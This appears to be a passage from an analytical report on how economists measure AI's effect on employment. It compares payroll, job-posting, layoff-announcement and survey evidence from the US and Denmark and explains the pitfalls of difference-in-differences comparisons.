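The comparison also can't detect a change that affects all workplaces equally, such as a general freeze on junior hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such wider effects are small. Their evidence is that the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20%, and that 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay. The stable share is fairly weak evidence about young workers, because they are a small part of those occupations. The survey answers are weaker still, because everyone surveyed had a job when the researchers selected them.

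### Whether the Danish results apply to the United States

Danish and American workers have taken up generative AI at similar rates, and Danish employers, like American ones, can hire and dismiss people at low cost. Most workers in the surveyed occupations negotiate their pay with their employer every year. Danish employers could therefore have responded within two years if chatbots were making junior staff unnecessary.

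The age of the Danish data is a bigger problem than the country it comes from. The records end in December 2024, before Anthropic launched Claude Code, and the survey covered chatbots but not AI agents. Much of the gap between the most and least exposed young US workers in ADP's data has opened since then.

Differences between industries may matter too. In California, claims rose especially sharply in the Bay Area and in technology-related industries. An average across Danish teachers, clerks and accountants is a poor guide to what happened at large American software companies, and the separate estimate for Danish software developers is much less precise than the average. The Danish results are strong evidence that firms could adopt the chatbots of 2024 widely without cutting junior jobs, but much weaker evidence about what US firms have done with the AI agents of 2026.

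### Where the studies agree and conflict

The US and Danish records both show fewer young people working in AI-exposed jobs or industries, without a comparable fall in total employment. Tucker's data and ADP's suggest that reduced hiring is the main cause. Reduced hiring would also explain why unemployment claims have not surged across California.

Hyman and colleagues take the increase in claims from California graduates as a sign that employers have laid off existing staff as well as slowed hiring. In ADP's data, however, young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave. Both can be true, because claims come mainly from workers who have earned enough to qualify, and these workers tend to be older.

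The findings on pay also differ. Orr and colleagues found that earnings fell by 13% among the most exposed new graduates, but Tucker found only slightly slower earnings growth among young workers in exposed industries, and base pay changed little in ADP's data. This is probably partly because Tucker's and ADP's figures describe people who found work in exposed industries or occupations, while Orr and colleagues also count graduates who had to take lower-paying work elsewhere.

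The most important disagreement is over whether the employers that adopt AI are the ones hiring fewer young people. In Denmark they are not. But a June 2026 review by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a US study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not. The US study infers adoption from job postings that mention AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such postings are a good measure of who uses chatbots. A firm that advertises for AI specialists may also differ from one that encourages its staff to use a chatbot, so the Danish and US results may reflect different kinds of adoption.

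## What job postings can detect

If employers shrink their junior staff by hiring fewer people, job postings should show it before payrolls or tax records do. In the imaginary occupation of 1,000,000 workers, cutting hiring by a quarter reduced employment by only 5% in the first year, but postings would probably fall by about a quarter almost at once. A 25% fall in postings therefore does not mean that 25% of the jobs have gone.

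Postings also describe the work on offer, which wage records don't. But companies write them to attract applicants, and the number of postings counted depends heavily on who collects them and how.

### How the main sources count openings

Lightcast, a labor market data company, gathers postings from company career pages, job boards and sites that aggregate listings. Iscenko and Curto Millet report in *Looking for the Ladder* that the company scans more than 220,000 online sources a day, removes duplicates and assigns each posting an occupation and an industry. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Lightcast labels a posting junior or senior only if its title or text clearly indicates that level, and labels all others intermediate.

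The large job site Indeed publishes an index of the postings on its site, with February 1, 2020 set to 100. The index is timely, but it can fall because employers move their advertisements to other sites.

Revelio Labs combines job postings with career profiles from LinkedIn. The profiles list each job's employer, title and dates, so researchers can estimate how many people a firm employs, hires and loses. Revelio estimates each position's seniority from the job itself, the person's work history and their age, but its postings have no seniority label and begin only in September 2021. The profiles overrepresent managers and professionals, and people often update them late.

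The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) counts job openings at a sample of about 21,000 US workplaces on the last business day of each month. An opening counts if work is available, the job could start within 30 days and the employer is recruiting from outside. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) has a headline about "AI-vulnerable fields" and reports that finance and professional services led October's openings. Because JOLTS does not record occupations, it can't show whether employers in those sectors wanted junior analysts, senior lawyers or receptionists.

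JOLTS counts the openings that exist on one day, while many studies of online data count new postings over a month or quarter. If employers open 100 jobs a month and fill each in one month, about 100 are open at any time. If filling a job starts to take two months, about 200 are open, even though employers are hiring no more people.

### Why a posting is not a hire

The number of postings can differ from the number of hires in either direction.

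| What happens | Postings | Outside hires |
|---|---|---|
| A call center fills ten positions from one advertisement | 1 | 10 |
| Two recruiters advertise the same job in different words | 2 | 1 |
| A company keeps an advertisement up to collect résumés | 1 | 0 |
| A company advertises a job, then promotes an employee into it | 1 | 0 |
| A bank hires a former intern without advertising | 0 | 1 |

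Differences between job postings and actual hiring don't distort the trend if they stay constant. If half of all hires always came from referrals, a 20% fall in hiring would still reduce postings by 20%. The trend becomes misleading when recruiting practices change. For example, companies might stop advertising graduate jobs publicly because AI tools let applicants flood them with applications. Postings would then fall even if hiring did not.

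The kinds of jobs that employers advertise online also change from year to year, which makes long-term comparisons difficult, according to *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve Board staff note (Liu and Webber, 2026).

Job titles also complicate claims about entry-level work. If a company renames its "junior analyst" jobs "analyst", Lightcast may relabel them from junior to intermediate. The count of junior postings would then fall even though the company is hiring the same kind of people for the same work. An employer could also keep the junior title but start asking for three years' experience, which would shut out new graduates without reducing the count.

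### How the starting date can create an AI effect

US job openings reached an exceptional peak in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. The table shows four JOLTS openings rates reported by Irwin, indexed to two different starting months.

| Month | Openings rate | Index, January 2021 = 100 | Index, March 2022 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 4.8% | 100 | 64 |
| March 2022 | 7.5% | 156 | 100 |
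| December 2025 | 4.0% | 83 | 53 |
| October 2026 | 4.6% | 96 | 61 |

A chart of the rate through October 2026 shows a collapse of 39% if it starts in March 2022, a boom followed by a fall to 4% below the starting level if it starts in January 2021, and a rise of 15% if it starts in December 2025.

Adding a comparison group doesn't necessarily correct the distortion from measuring at the peak of a hiring boom. Suppose postings in exposed and other occupations both stood at 100 before the boom. Exposed postings then doubled to 200, the others rose to 140, and both returned to 100. Measured from the peak, exposed postings fell by 50% and the others by 29%. A difference-in-differences estimate would show exposed postings falling by 21 percentage points more, though both groups are back where they started.

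Many widely repeated figures start at or near the 2022 peak. The Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026) reports that New York's entry-level postings fell by roughly 37% between 2022 and 2024, and describes the decline as structural rather than temporary. Because 2022 was the peak year, comparing those two years cannot distinguish a structural decline from the end of a boom. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, describes another popular comparison: US share prices have risen by more than 70% since late 2022, while job openings have fallen by more than 30%. Late 2022 was near a low for share prices and soon after the peak in openings, so this starting date makes both changes look larger.

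An earlier starting date can also exaggerate AI's role. The University of Minnesota Duluth's *You've got your degree–now what?* reports that highly exposed occupations fell from nearly 60% of entry-level postings in 2020 to 44.7% in March 2026. Only about half of that fall, 7.6 points, came after ChatGPT's release.

Even if job openings return to their old level, AI may have had an effect, since openings might have settled at a higher level without it. To find out, researchers need to compare the trends in openings for occupations exposed to AI and for other occupations before ChatGPT, and see whether the difference between them changed afterward.

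### When postings in exposed occupations began to fall

Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, which sells AI systems, examined more than 238 million US job postings from September 2019 to August 2025. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using the same 2023 scores as the study of ADP's payroll data. Postings in the most exposed fifth peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply during the rest of that year. The decline began more than six months before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot have caused it.

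Postings for AI-exposed occupations had also dropped more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause. This placebo test suggests that hiring in these occupations is unusually sensitive to economic shocks. Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the 2022 decline mainly to rising interest rates.

They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like discrimination against the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year. The 22-to-25 age band loses a quarter of its workers, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds replace them. Older bands stay the same size because workers from the band below replace those who age out.

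If employers had stopped wanting junior workers in particular, junior postings should have fallen more than senior ones. In the Lightcast data, both fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and junior postings stabilized sooner.

Audoly, Guerin and Topa ran a more formal test in the New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026). They also used Lightcast data, from 2018 to 2025, but measured exposure with Anthropic's data on observed AI use and classed occupations scoring at least 0.2 as highly exposed. For each quarter, they estimated the gap in postings between these occupations and the rest, relative to the gap in the third quarter of 2022. This method removes permanent differences between occupations and changes that affect all of them equally.

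If AI were reducing hiring, the gap in job postings between more and less exposed occupations should have been flat before ChatGPT and grown lastingly after it. The gap began to open before 2022, showed no clear break after ChatGPT and stabilized after 2023. Within highly exposed occupations, the difference between junior and senior postings fluctuated without a clear trend. The New York Fed economists conclude that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but is not its main cause.

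The stable gap in job postings after 2023 is evidence against a growing cut in hiring, but it doesn't rule out gradual displacement, because even a constant cut keeps reducing employment for years. If employers hire 20% fewer 22-year-olds each year than they did before the cut, and workers join only at that age, the 22-to-25 group is 5% smaller after one year, 10% smaller after two and 20% smaller after four. The widening employment gap in ADP's records is therefore consistent with a stable gap in postings. Neither pattern identifies the cause of the original cut.

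The two US studies use different exposure scores, but both use Lightcast's postings, so any flaw in its coverage could affect both. Evidence from the United Kingdom is similar. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) uses official counts of online job adverts and finds that postings in more exposed occupations have fallen relative to others since ChatGPT's release, but that the relationship between exposure and postings was already changing before then. It also finds a correlation of 0.82 between exposure and suitability for remote work, which makes their effects hard to separate by comparing occupations.

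### Firms that recruit people to integrate AI

Occupation-level studies can't show whether the employers using AI are the ones that cut hiring. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used Revelio's job postings to identify employers that had adopted AI, and its career profiles to count their junior and senior staff. The figures here come from the May 2026 version.

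Terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model" appeared in about 603,000 of the 198.8 million job postings searched. A language model then identified about 132,000 of these as postings for "integrators", workers who would build generative AI into the firm's own work. Any firm with at least one integrator posting counted as an adopter. The 10,433 adopters, out of 281,111 firms, accounted for about 16% of employment in the sample.

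Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed parallel paths from 2015 through 2022. From early 2023, junior employment fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment showed no such break. Comparing junior with senior staff inside the same firms also gave a relative decline of about 9% for juniors. This design removes shocks that affect all of a firm's staff equally, as the firm-wide controls in the ADP study do, and it also removes industry-wide shifts between juniors and seniors.

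The main cause was again reduced hiring. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter relative to other firms, which Hosseini and Lichtinger describe as a fall of about 80% from an average of 5.06. That average appears to cover all firms, most of them much smaller than the adopters. Adopters made about 30 hires per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so a reduction of four is closer to 25% of their junior hiring. An 80% fall would also be hard to reconcile with the 9% decline in junior employment.

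Most adopters had not yet posted an integrator job when the group's junior employment began to fall. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month posted their first such job, which adds up to roughly 500 of the 10,433 adopters. Employers may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest. Or the kinds of firms that later recruited integrators may have been cutting junior jobs for other reasons.

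A second analysis lines firms up by the date of their first integrator posting. It found no significant difference from other firms in the two years before that date. A decline began about two quarters afterward and reached 8% after two years. This timing makes an unrelated shock in early 2023 a less convincing explanation. But firms choose when to adopt AI, and a plan to reorganize could lead a company both to recruit an integrator and to stop hiring juniors.

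At firms that adopted AI, junior jobs in highly exposed occupations fell by about 7% relative to those in less exposed occupations between late 2022 and early 2025. This is consistent with displacement, but it reversed only about half of the roughly 14% relative rise between early 2018 and late 2022. Senior jobs in exposed occupations kept growing, which the end of a hiring boom alone would not explain.

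The wording of postings offers some evidence that employers redesigned junior jobs. In a sample of 1,000 firms, tasks more exposed to AI became less common in junior postings at firms that adopted AI, though this estimate was only marginally significant. They did not become less common in those firms' senior postings. Tasks that had mostly belonged to senior jobs did not move into junior postings, so there was no sign that AI was letting juniors take over more advanced work.

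### Two studies of adopters' total postings

Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that total postings fell at adopters from early 2023, relative to other firms. Liu and Webber found no negative effect on later postings at firms that had asked for AI or machine learning skills. They caution against reading their estimates as causal, but a causal reading would imply that AI adoption raised postings in 2025 by 0.04% to 0.13%. They also found no fall in postings in industries where more businesses reported using AI.

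Liu and Webber's comparison could miss a one-time cut earlier in 2023, because their data start that September, after the decline in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study had begun. Hosseini and Lichtinger measure postings against each firm's average before 2022, but their postings data begin only in September 2021, during the hiring boom. If adopters had expanded recruiting more than other firms, a return to normal hiring would look like an effect of adoption. The study's employment results don't have this problem, because those data go back to 2015.

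The studies also define adoption differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger tried to exclude AI producers, but a definition based on postings that ask for machine learning skills can include fast-growing companies that build AI products. Total postings can stay level while a firm replaces junior openings with senior ones, so Liu and Webber's result is weak evidence about entry-level work.

### The falling entry-level share

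*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, found that entry-level jobs had become a smaller share of postings in industries with widespread AI use (described in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). Over the year to June 2026, their share in these industries was between 3% and 8% lower than its 2021–2026 average. The entry-level share across the broader economy was almost unchanged. The report also estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic trends would imply.

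If the 3% to 8% is a relative decline, as the wording suggests, it is modest. For example, an average share of 20% would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. The average also includes the boom years, when employers short of staff may have been more willing to hire beginners.

The entry-level share of job postings can fall because there are fewer entry-level postings or because there are more postings for experienced workers. Suppose an industry advertises 1,000 jobs, 200 of them entry-level. The share falls from 20% to 19% if entry-level postings drop to 188 and the others stay at 800. It also falls to 19% if entry-level postings stay at 200 and the others rise to 853. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) shows that no statistical adjustment can determine from the share alone which change occurred, and argues that publishers of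 such indices should release the underlying counts.

Comparing industries controls for changes that affect the whole economy, but not for the effects of interest rates or pandemic overhiring on technology and finance. According to the report, both may have contributed to the shortfall in white-collar jobs.

### What would reconcile the results

The entry-level share and the firm comparison suggest that employers using AI have shifted hiring away from juniors, while the Lightcast studies find junior and senior postings moving together. These findings conflict less than they seem, partly because adopters are a small part of the market, making roughly an eighth of the junior hires in Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample. If adopters cut junior hiring by a quarter, total junior hiring would fall by about 3%, or perhaps twice that in exposed occupations, where they account for more of the hiring.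 A change of that size could easily be indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations in national postings. Juniors whom adopters turned away may also have found work at other firms, in which case the loss at adopters overstates the national loss.

Timing could account for some of the difference. Iscenko and Curto Millet's postings end in August 2025 and the New York Fed's in 2025, while the entry-level share covers the year to June 2026. If employers began shifting away from junior hires when newer AI agents arrived, the change would appear mainly in the later data.

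The studies also define junior work differently. Lightcast relies on an advertisement's wording, while Revelio partly relies on the worker's age and history. If employers advertised the same junior jobs but filled them with more experienced applicants, junior postings would hold steady while the number of employed beginners fell. Researchers could test this with data that link each posting to the person hired.

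Remote work could also explain any result that depends on occupations exposed to AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) uses 407 million job postings and 243 million hires from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia to argue that it is premature to blame AI for the fall in early-career hiring.

A more direct test would apply Hosseini and Lichtinger's list of adopters to Lightcast's junior and senior postings, which start before the hiring boom. If adoption reduced demand for juniors, adopters' junior postings should have fallen relative to their senior postings, and should also be lower relative to other employers' junior postings than they were before the boom. If junior and senior postings both returned to their earlier paths, the end of the boom would better explain the decline.

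## What announced layoffs and self-reports can detect

Payrolls, tax records and job postings can show that employers are hiring fewer junior staff, but they don't record why. In layoff announcements and surveys, employers or workers do report a cause. Either may be mistaken, and employers also have reasons to mislead.

### How Challenger counts job cuts

The most widely quoted US figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and groups them by reason. Its *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) counted nearly 450 separate layoff plans that month, covering 153,074 jobs, an average of about 340 each.

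Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that Challenger, Gray & Christmas relies on the reasons employers give, so its count does not independently measure what caused each cut. The firm's *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* (2026) attributes 253,206 of the year's 1,206,374 announced cuts to market and economic conditions, 191,480 to closures of stores, units or departments, 133,611 to restructuring and 54,836 to AI. These categories overlap. A company that shuts its call center after buying an AI system could truthfully describe the cuts as a closure, a restructuring or an effect of AI.

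Challenger has tracked AI as a reason for layoffs only since 2023. It therefore has no figures on how often employers blamed AI before ChatGPT, when AI could not yet have replaced many people.

The number of cuts attributed to AI swings widely from month to month.

| Month | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 35,553 | 142 | 0.4% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
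| June 2026 | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

eWeek's *AI Is Now the Leading Reason Employers Cite for Layoffs* (2026) described a sharp climb in the AI share from January to May, but by October the share had almost vanished. AI did not become less capable over the summer. The swings mostly reflect when a few large employers announced their plans and how they explained them, so one month's figure says little about the trend.

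The November figures come from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 中财网. The article also reports that Challenger counted 142,393 cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts. More than a quarter of the AI-attributed cuts came in May. In November, consumer goods makers and insurers joined technology companies in citing AI for layoffs, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

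### Why an announcement is not a completed layoff

CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, warns that Challenger's count does not separate cuts planned for next month from cuts planned for years ahead, or layoffs from cuts made by not replacing people who quit or retire. The count also misses jobs that a company eliminates in small batches over a long period. Some announced cuts may never happen.

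Procter & Gamble's plan shows how much a monthly layoff count can depend on when job cuts are recorded. In November 2026, the company said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). *More Than 7,600 Workers Hit by Pre-Thanksgiving Layoff Announcements* (Puri, 2026) puts the reduction at up to 7,000 jobs. If Challenger recorded the whole plan under AI in November, the plan made up a third of that month's AI total. Spread evenly over the period, the reduction would come to fewer than 200 jobs a month, and retirements might account for many of them.

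Announcements can rise while actual layoffs fall. Announced cuts increased by 71% in November, but new claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026).

Some companies have announced layoffs that they never carried out. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, described research on these "phantom layoffs" to Lichtenberg for *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (2026). Companies announced them because share prices tended to rise on news of job cuts, but the prices stopped rising once investors noticed that the cuts weren't happening. Many announced layoffs are real, though. Hyman and colleagues found that unemployment claims in California jumped when six large employers that had linked layoffs to AI let people go.

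### What legally required notices cover

Layoff notices are closer to a record of completed layoffs. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a large layoff or closure. It covers closures that put at least 50 people at one site out of work, and layoffs of at least 50 people who make up at least a third of a site's workforce. Layoffs of 500 or more people at one site are covered regardless of their share of the workforce. Some states have lower thresholds.

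Employers send layoff notices to state authorities, and each notice gives a place, a number of workers and a date. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) reports that notices filed by the end of November covered more than 4,000 workers due to lose their jobs in December. The ice cream maker Dreyer's accounted for 2,346 of them and Comcast for 875.

Layoff notices leave out most small layoffs, all hiring freezes and any staff reductions through retirement. Federal law also doesn't require employers to state whether AI was the cause, though some lawmakers have proposed requiring this. Analysts who use the notices to count AI layoffs therefore have to rely on what companies said elsewhere.

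### Reasons to credit or blame AI

A company that cuts staff because of weak sales or overhiring can credit AI and present the cuts as progress instead of admitting to a problem. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, suspected in January 2026 that some companies were doing this to please investors, according to Lichtenberg. The practice is known as "AI-washing".

Cappelli advised reading past the headlines, because companies often say only that they expect AI to take over the work. They may have cut the jobs before knowing whether AI can do it. If AI never does the work, it has not displaced those workers, even though they lost their jobs because the company wrongly expected it to replace them.

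Oxford Economics also argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster, and generally it was not. This is evidence against mass replacement, but it can't show whether the employers who cite AI are wrong. If AI had replaced 208,000 workers, about 0.13% of US employment, over three and a half years without reducing output, output per worker would be only about 0.13% higher at the end, a change too small to detect in the national figures.

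An employer can truthfully cite AI as the reason for layoffs even when AI does none of the work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in a statement quoted by CBS News (2026) that the money for the eliminated roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the people in them. If a company dismisses 1,000 recruiters to help pay for data centers, its spending on AI caused the layoffs, but they are not displacement because no technology took over the recruiters' work.

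The Congressional Research Service suggests that employers may also want to hide AI's role, to avoid opposition from their staff or a tax on AI adoption. A company that stops hiring graduates doesn't need to explain why. So announcements of AI layoffs may overstate AI's role in the cuts they cover and miss most of the displacement elsewhere.

### How 208,000 compares with all layoffs

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the 1.5 to 1.8 million US workers who lose their jobs in a typical month.

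Challenger's count is similar, at about 193,000 from the start of 2023 through October 2026. The agreement suggests that both organizations count announcements similarly. It doesn't confirm the employers' explanations, because both counts depend on them.

AI's 21% share in 2026 is a share of announced job cuts, not of all layoffs. Employers announced about 63,000 cuts a month that year, equal to about 4% of the number of people who lose their jobs in a month. If AI had caused 21% of all layoffs, more than 300,000 people would have lost their jobs to it every month.

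Goldman's model produces a larger figure than its count of announcements. As of June, the bank estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month on balance. Unlike the count, this estimate can include hires that employers never made, but it depends on assumptions about what would have happened without AI. A monthly change in payrolls must reach 122,000 to be statistically significant, so the headline job count can neither confirm nor refute an effect this small.

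### Why 3% of workers means millions of people

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed US adults between July 30 and August 4, 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job due to AI since 2023, about 95% said they had not, and the rest were unsure (Dixon 2026, *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*).

About 162 million people were employed in the United States that summer, and 3% of them is 4.9 million, more than 23 times Goldman's count. Dixon, however, considered 3% surprisingly low.

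| Measure | What it covers | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman's count | Layoffs that companies publicly attributed to AI | 5,000 |
| Goldman's model | Net reduction in jobs in affected industries | 11,000 |
| YouGov survey, scaled up | Employed people who say they lost a job to AI | 113,000 |
| All US layoffs | Layoffs for any reason | 1.5–1.8 million |

Sampling error alone can't explain the gap. The 3% is about 38 respondents. A simple random sample of this size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 4%, and even 2% would be more than 3 million people.

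Some of the gap comes from what each source counts. The survey can pick up layoffs at small companies, unannounced layoffs and layoffs for which the employer gave another reason. But it left out everyone who was unemployed at the time, including people who had lost a job to AI and not found another. Only about 7 million people were unemployed, so even if a tenth of them had lost a job to AI, they would add just 700,000.

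Mistaken answers could account for nearly all of the rest. When an event is rare, the people who have not experienced it vastly outnumber those who have, so even a low error rate among them can swamp the true cases:

share saying yes = (true share × share of them who say yes) + (share of everyone else × their error rate)

Suppose Goldman's count were complete, so that only 0.13% of workers had lost a job to AI. A sample of 1,250 workers would include one or two of them. If 2.9% of the others, about 36 people, wrongly reported losing a job to AI, the survey would show a rate of 3% even though 97% of respondents had answered correctly. Errors in the opposite direction could not offset this, because only one or two people could wrongly answer no.

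Respondents can give wrong answers without lying. They may click carelessly, misremember when they lost a job or count older kinds of automation as AI. They may also guess why they lost the job, since, as Dixon notes, it is hard for workers to know whether AI was to blame. YouGov's respondents had chosen to join its online panel, so they may differ from other workers.

The calculation doesn't prove that Goldman's count is right. If the true share were 1%, or 1.6 million workers, an error rate of 2% would also produce a survey result of about 3%. Pollsters could help narrow the range by asking a placebo question, such as whether people had lost a job to a technology that doesn't exist.

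An earlier survey shows that people report too many job losses even when AI isn't mentioned. In Verasight's *Job loss affected more than one-in-ten Americans in the past year*, 13.5% of 971 adults surveyed in summer 2025 said they had lost a job within 12 months. Among all U.S. adults, that would be about 35 million people, but there are only 1.5 to 1.8 million layoffs a month, or 18 to 22 million a year. Some respondents may have counted jobs they quit, or jobs they lost more than a year earlier.

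Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* covers the 139 respondents who reported a job loss. About 4% of them said AI had replaced their role, and another 9% said AI had reduced the need for it. The first group, about five people, is the basis for an estimate of about 1.4 million adults displaced by AI. Including the second group raises the estimate to 4.6 million.

Other surveys of laid-off workers give much higher shares. CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026) reports that the share of workers who suspected AI was nine percentage points higher than the share who had received direct confirmation. "Played a role" is also a much looser standard than "replaced my role".

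Questions about acquaintances produce large numbers for another reason. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Many people can know the same laid-off worker. If only 0.13% of workers had lost a job to AI, and each respondent knew 250 workers chosen at random, about 28% would know at least one of them:

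1 − (1 − 0.0013)^250 ≈ 0.28

The poll result is therefore compatible with a very small share of jobs lost, though it doesn't show that the respondents were right about the cause.

### What businesses report

The Census Bureau surveys employers through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). It divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into panels of about 200,000, and Goldschlag puts the response rate at 10% to 15%, or 20,000 to 30,000 businesses per panel. In late 2025 and early 2026, the bureau added questions about AI's effects. More than 95% of firms said AI had not changed their number of employees. About half of the rest reported an increase and half a decrease, so fewer than 3% of firms said AI had reduced their headcount.

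About 44% of firms that used AI said it supplemented what their workers did, while 10% said it replaced some tasks and 11% said it created new ones. Of the firms that automated tasks, 71% said it affected only a small number of tasks.

The share of firms reporting an effect from AI can be very different from the share of jobs affected. An economy with 995 firms of 10 people each and five firms of 10,000 would have roughly 60,000 jobs. If the five large firms each used AI to cut a tenth of their staff, the economy would lose 5,000 jobs, or 8%, but 99.5% of firms would truthfully report no effect. To rule this out, the survey would need a question about how many jobs each firm had added or eliminated because of AI.

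Managers may also find survey questions about AI's effects hard to answer. Goldschlag notes that the longer a firm uses AI, the harder it is to separate AI's effects from those of the other investments the firm makes alongside it. The person filling in the survey may also not know why another department canceled its graduate program.

Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. According to Goldschlag's summary of the results, 89% to 91% of firms reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the past three years, but only 39% to 42% expected no effect over the next three.

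Mixing these answers would badly distort a claim about current job losses. A headline saying that most executives expect AI to affect employment or productivity would be true, but it would not mean that most had cut jobs or planned to. An expected effect on employment could be an increase.

The answers about the past may also miss hiring cuts that employers made because they expected AI to do the work later. A manager who has stopped recruiting junior analysts because AI might do their work in two years could reasonably answer that AI has had no effect so far. A survey could catch such cases by asking firms whether expectations about AI had already changed their hiring.

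### How new wording raised measured AI use

Until the fall of 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in the production of goods and services". In November 2025, it changed the wording to "in any business function". A bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one without changing how it used AI.

Measured AI use rose from 10% of firms in September to 17% in November. Under the old question, it had risen from about 4% to 10% over nearly two years, or roughly 0.3 percentage points a month. At that pace, real growth would explain less than one point of the seven-point jump.

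By December 2026, the latest figure was 25.0%, according to Lichtenberg. Almost half of the 15-percentage-point increase from September 2025, when the figure was 10%, came from the new wording. A chart that joined the two series would also show AI use jumping by 70% at once with no matching fall in employment, which readers could mistake for evidence that rapid adoption doesn't eliminate jobs.

Estimates from other sources differ even more because they use different definitions and cover different businesses.

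| Source | What counts as using AI | Share of businesses |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS, September 2025 | Use in producing goods or services | 10% |
| BTOS, November 2025 | Use in any business function | 17% |
| Ramp, February 2026 | A paid AI subscription, among clients of this expense-management company | 48% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | Use of language models to generate text, US firms | 54% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | Use of any AI-related technology, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, US firms | 78% |

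The definition of AI use also determines which firms a displacement study treats as adopters. Under the old Census question, a company that used AI only to screen job applicants or answer staff questions would count as a non-user. If it then cut its human resources team, the study would count those job losses in the comparison group, which would make AI's measured effect smaller. Under the broadest definition, a factory that has used robots for years would count as an adopter, even though job losses there might have nothing to do with language models.

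## Separating AI from other causes of job loss

Employers and workers often don't know why a job disappeared, so researchers try to estimate AI's effect from employment data instead. They have to compare actual employment with what it would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, no experiment compares a world with AI to one without it. Researchers therefore have to estimate employment without AI, usually from another group of workers or an earlier trend.

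Suppose exposed occupations employed 1,000 young people before ChatGPT and employ 900 now. AI reduced employment by 150 jobs if it would otherwise have grown to 1,050, but by none if a recession would have cut it to 900 anyway.

### How difference-in-differences works

Difference-in-differences uses a less exposed group to estimate how employment would have changed without AI:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

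| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Less exposed occupations | 1,000 | 1,050 | +5% |
| Difference | | | −15 points |

The estimate of −15 points relies on the assumption that exposed occupations would also have grown by 5%.

Studies that cover many occupations and dates use a regression. In simplified form, the one in Lambert and Schindler is

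outcome = β × (exposure × after) + occupation effect + date effect + error

The variable "After" is 0 before the period of interest and 1 during it. The occupation effect removes permanent differences between occupations, and the date effect removes changes that affect all of them equally. β is then the additional change in the outcome for each unit of exposure.

Nothing in this equation is specific to AI, because β captures anything that changed more in exposed occupations than in others. It measures the effect of AI only under three conditions:

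1. Without AI, employment in the two groups would have followed parallel trends.
2. No other shock hit exposed occupations harder during the same period.
3. AI did not change employment in the comparison group.

Nobody can test the first condition directly, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel before AI. If exposed occupations were already falling behind by 3 points a year, that trend could account for 9 points of a 15-point gap after three years. Earlier parallel trends support the condition, but a new shock other than AI can still separate the groups later.

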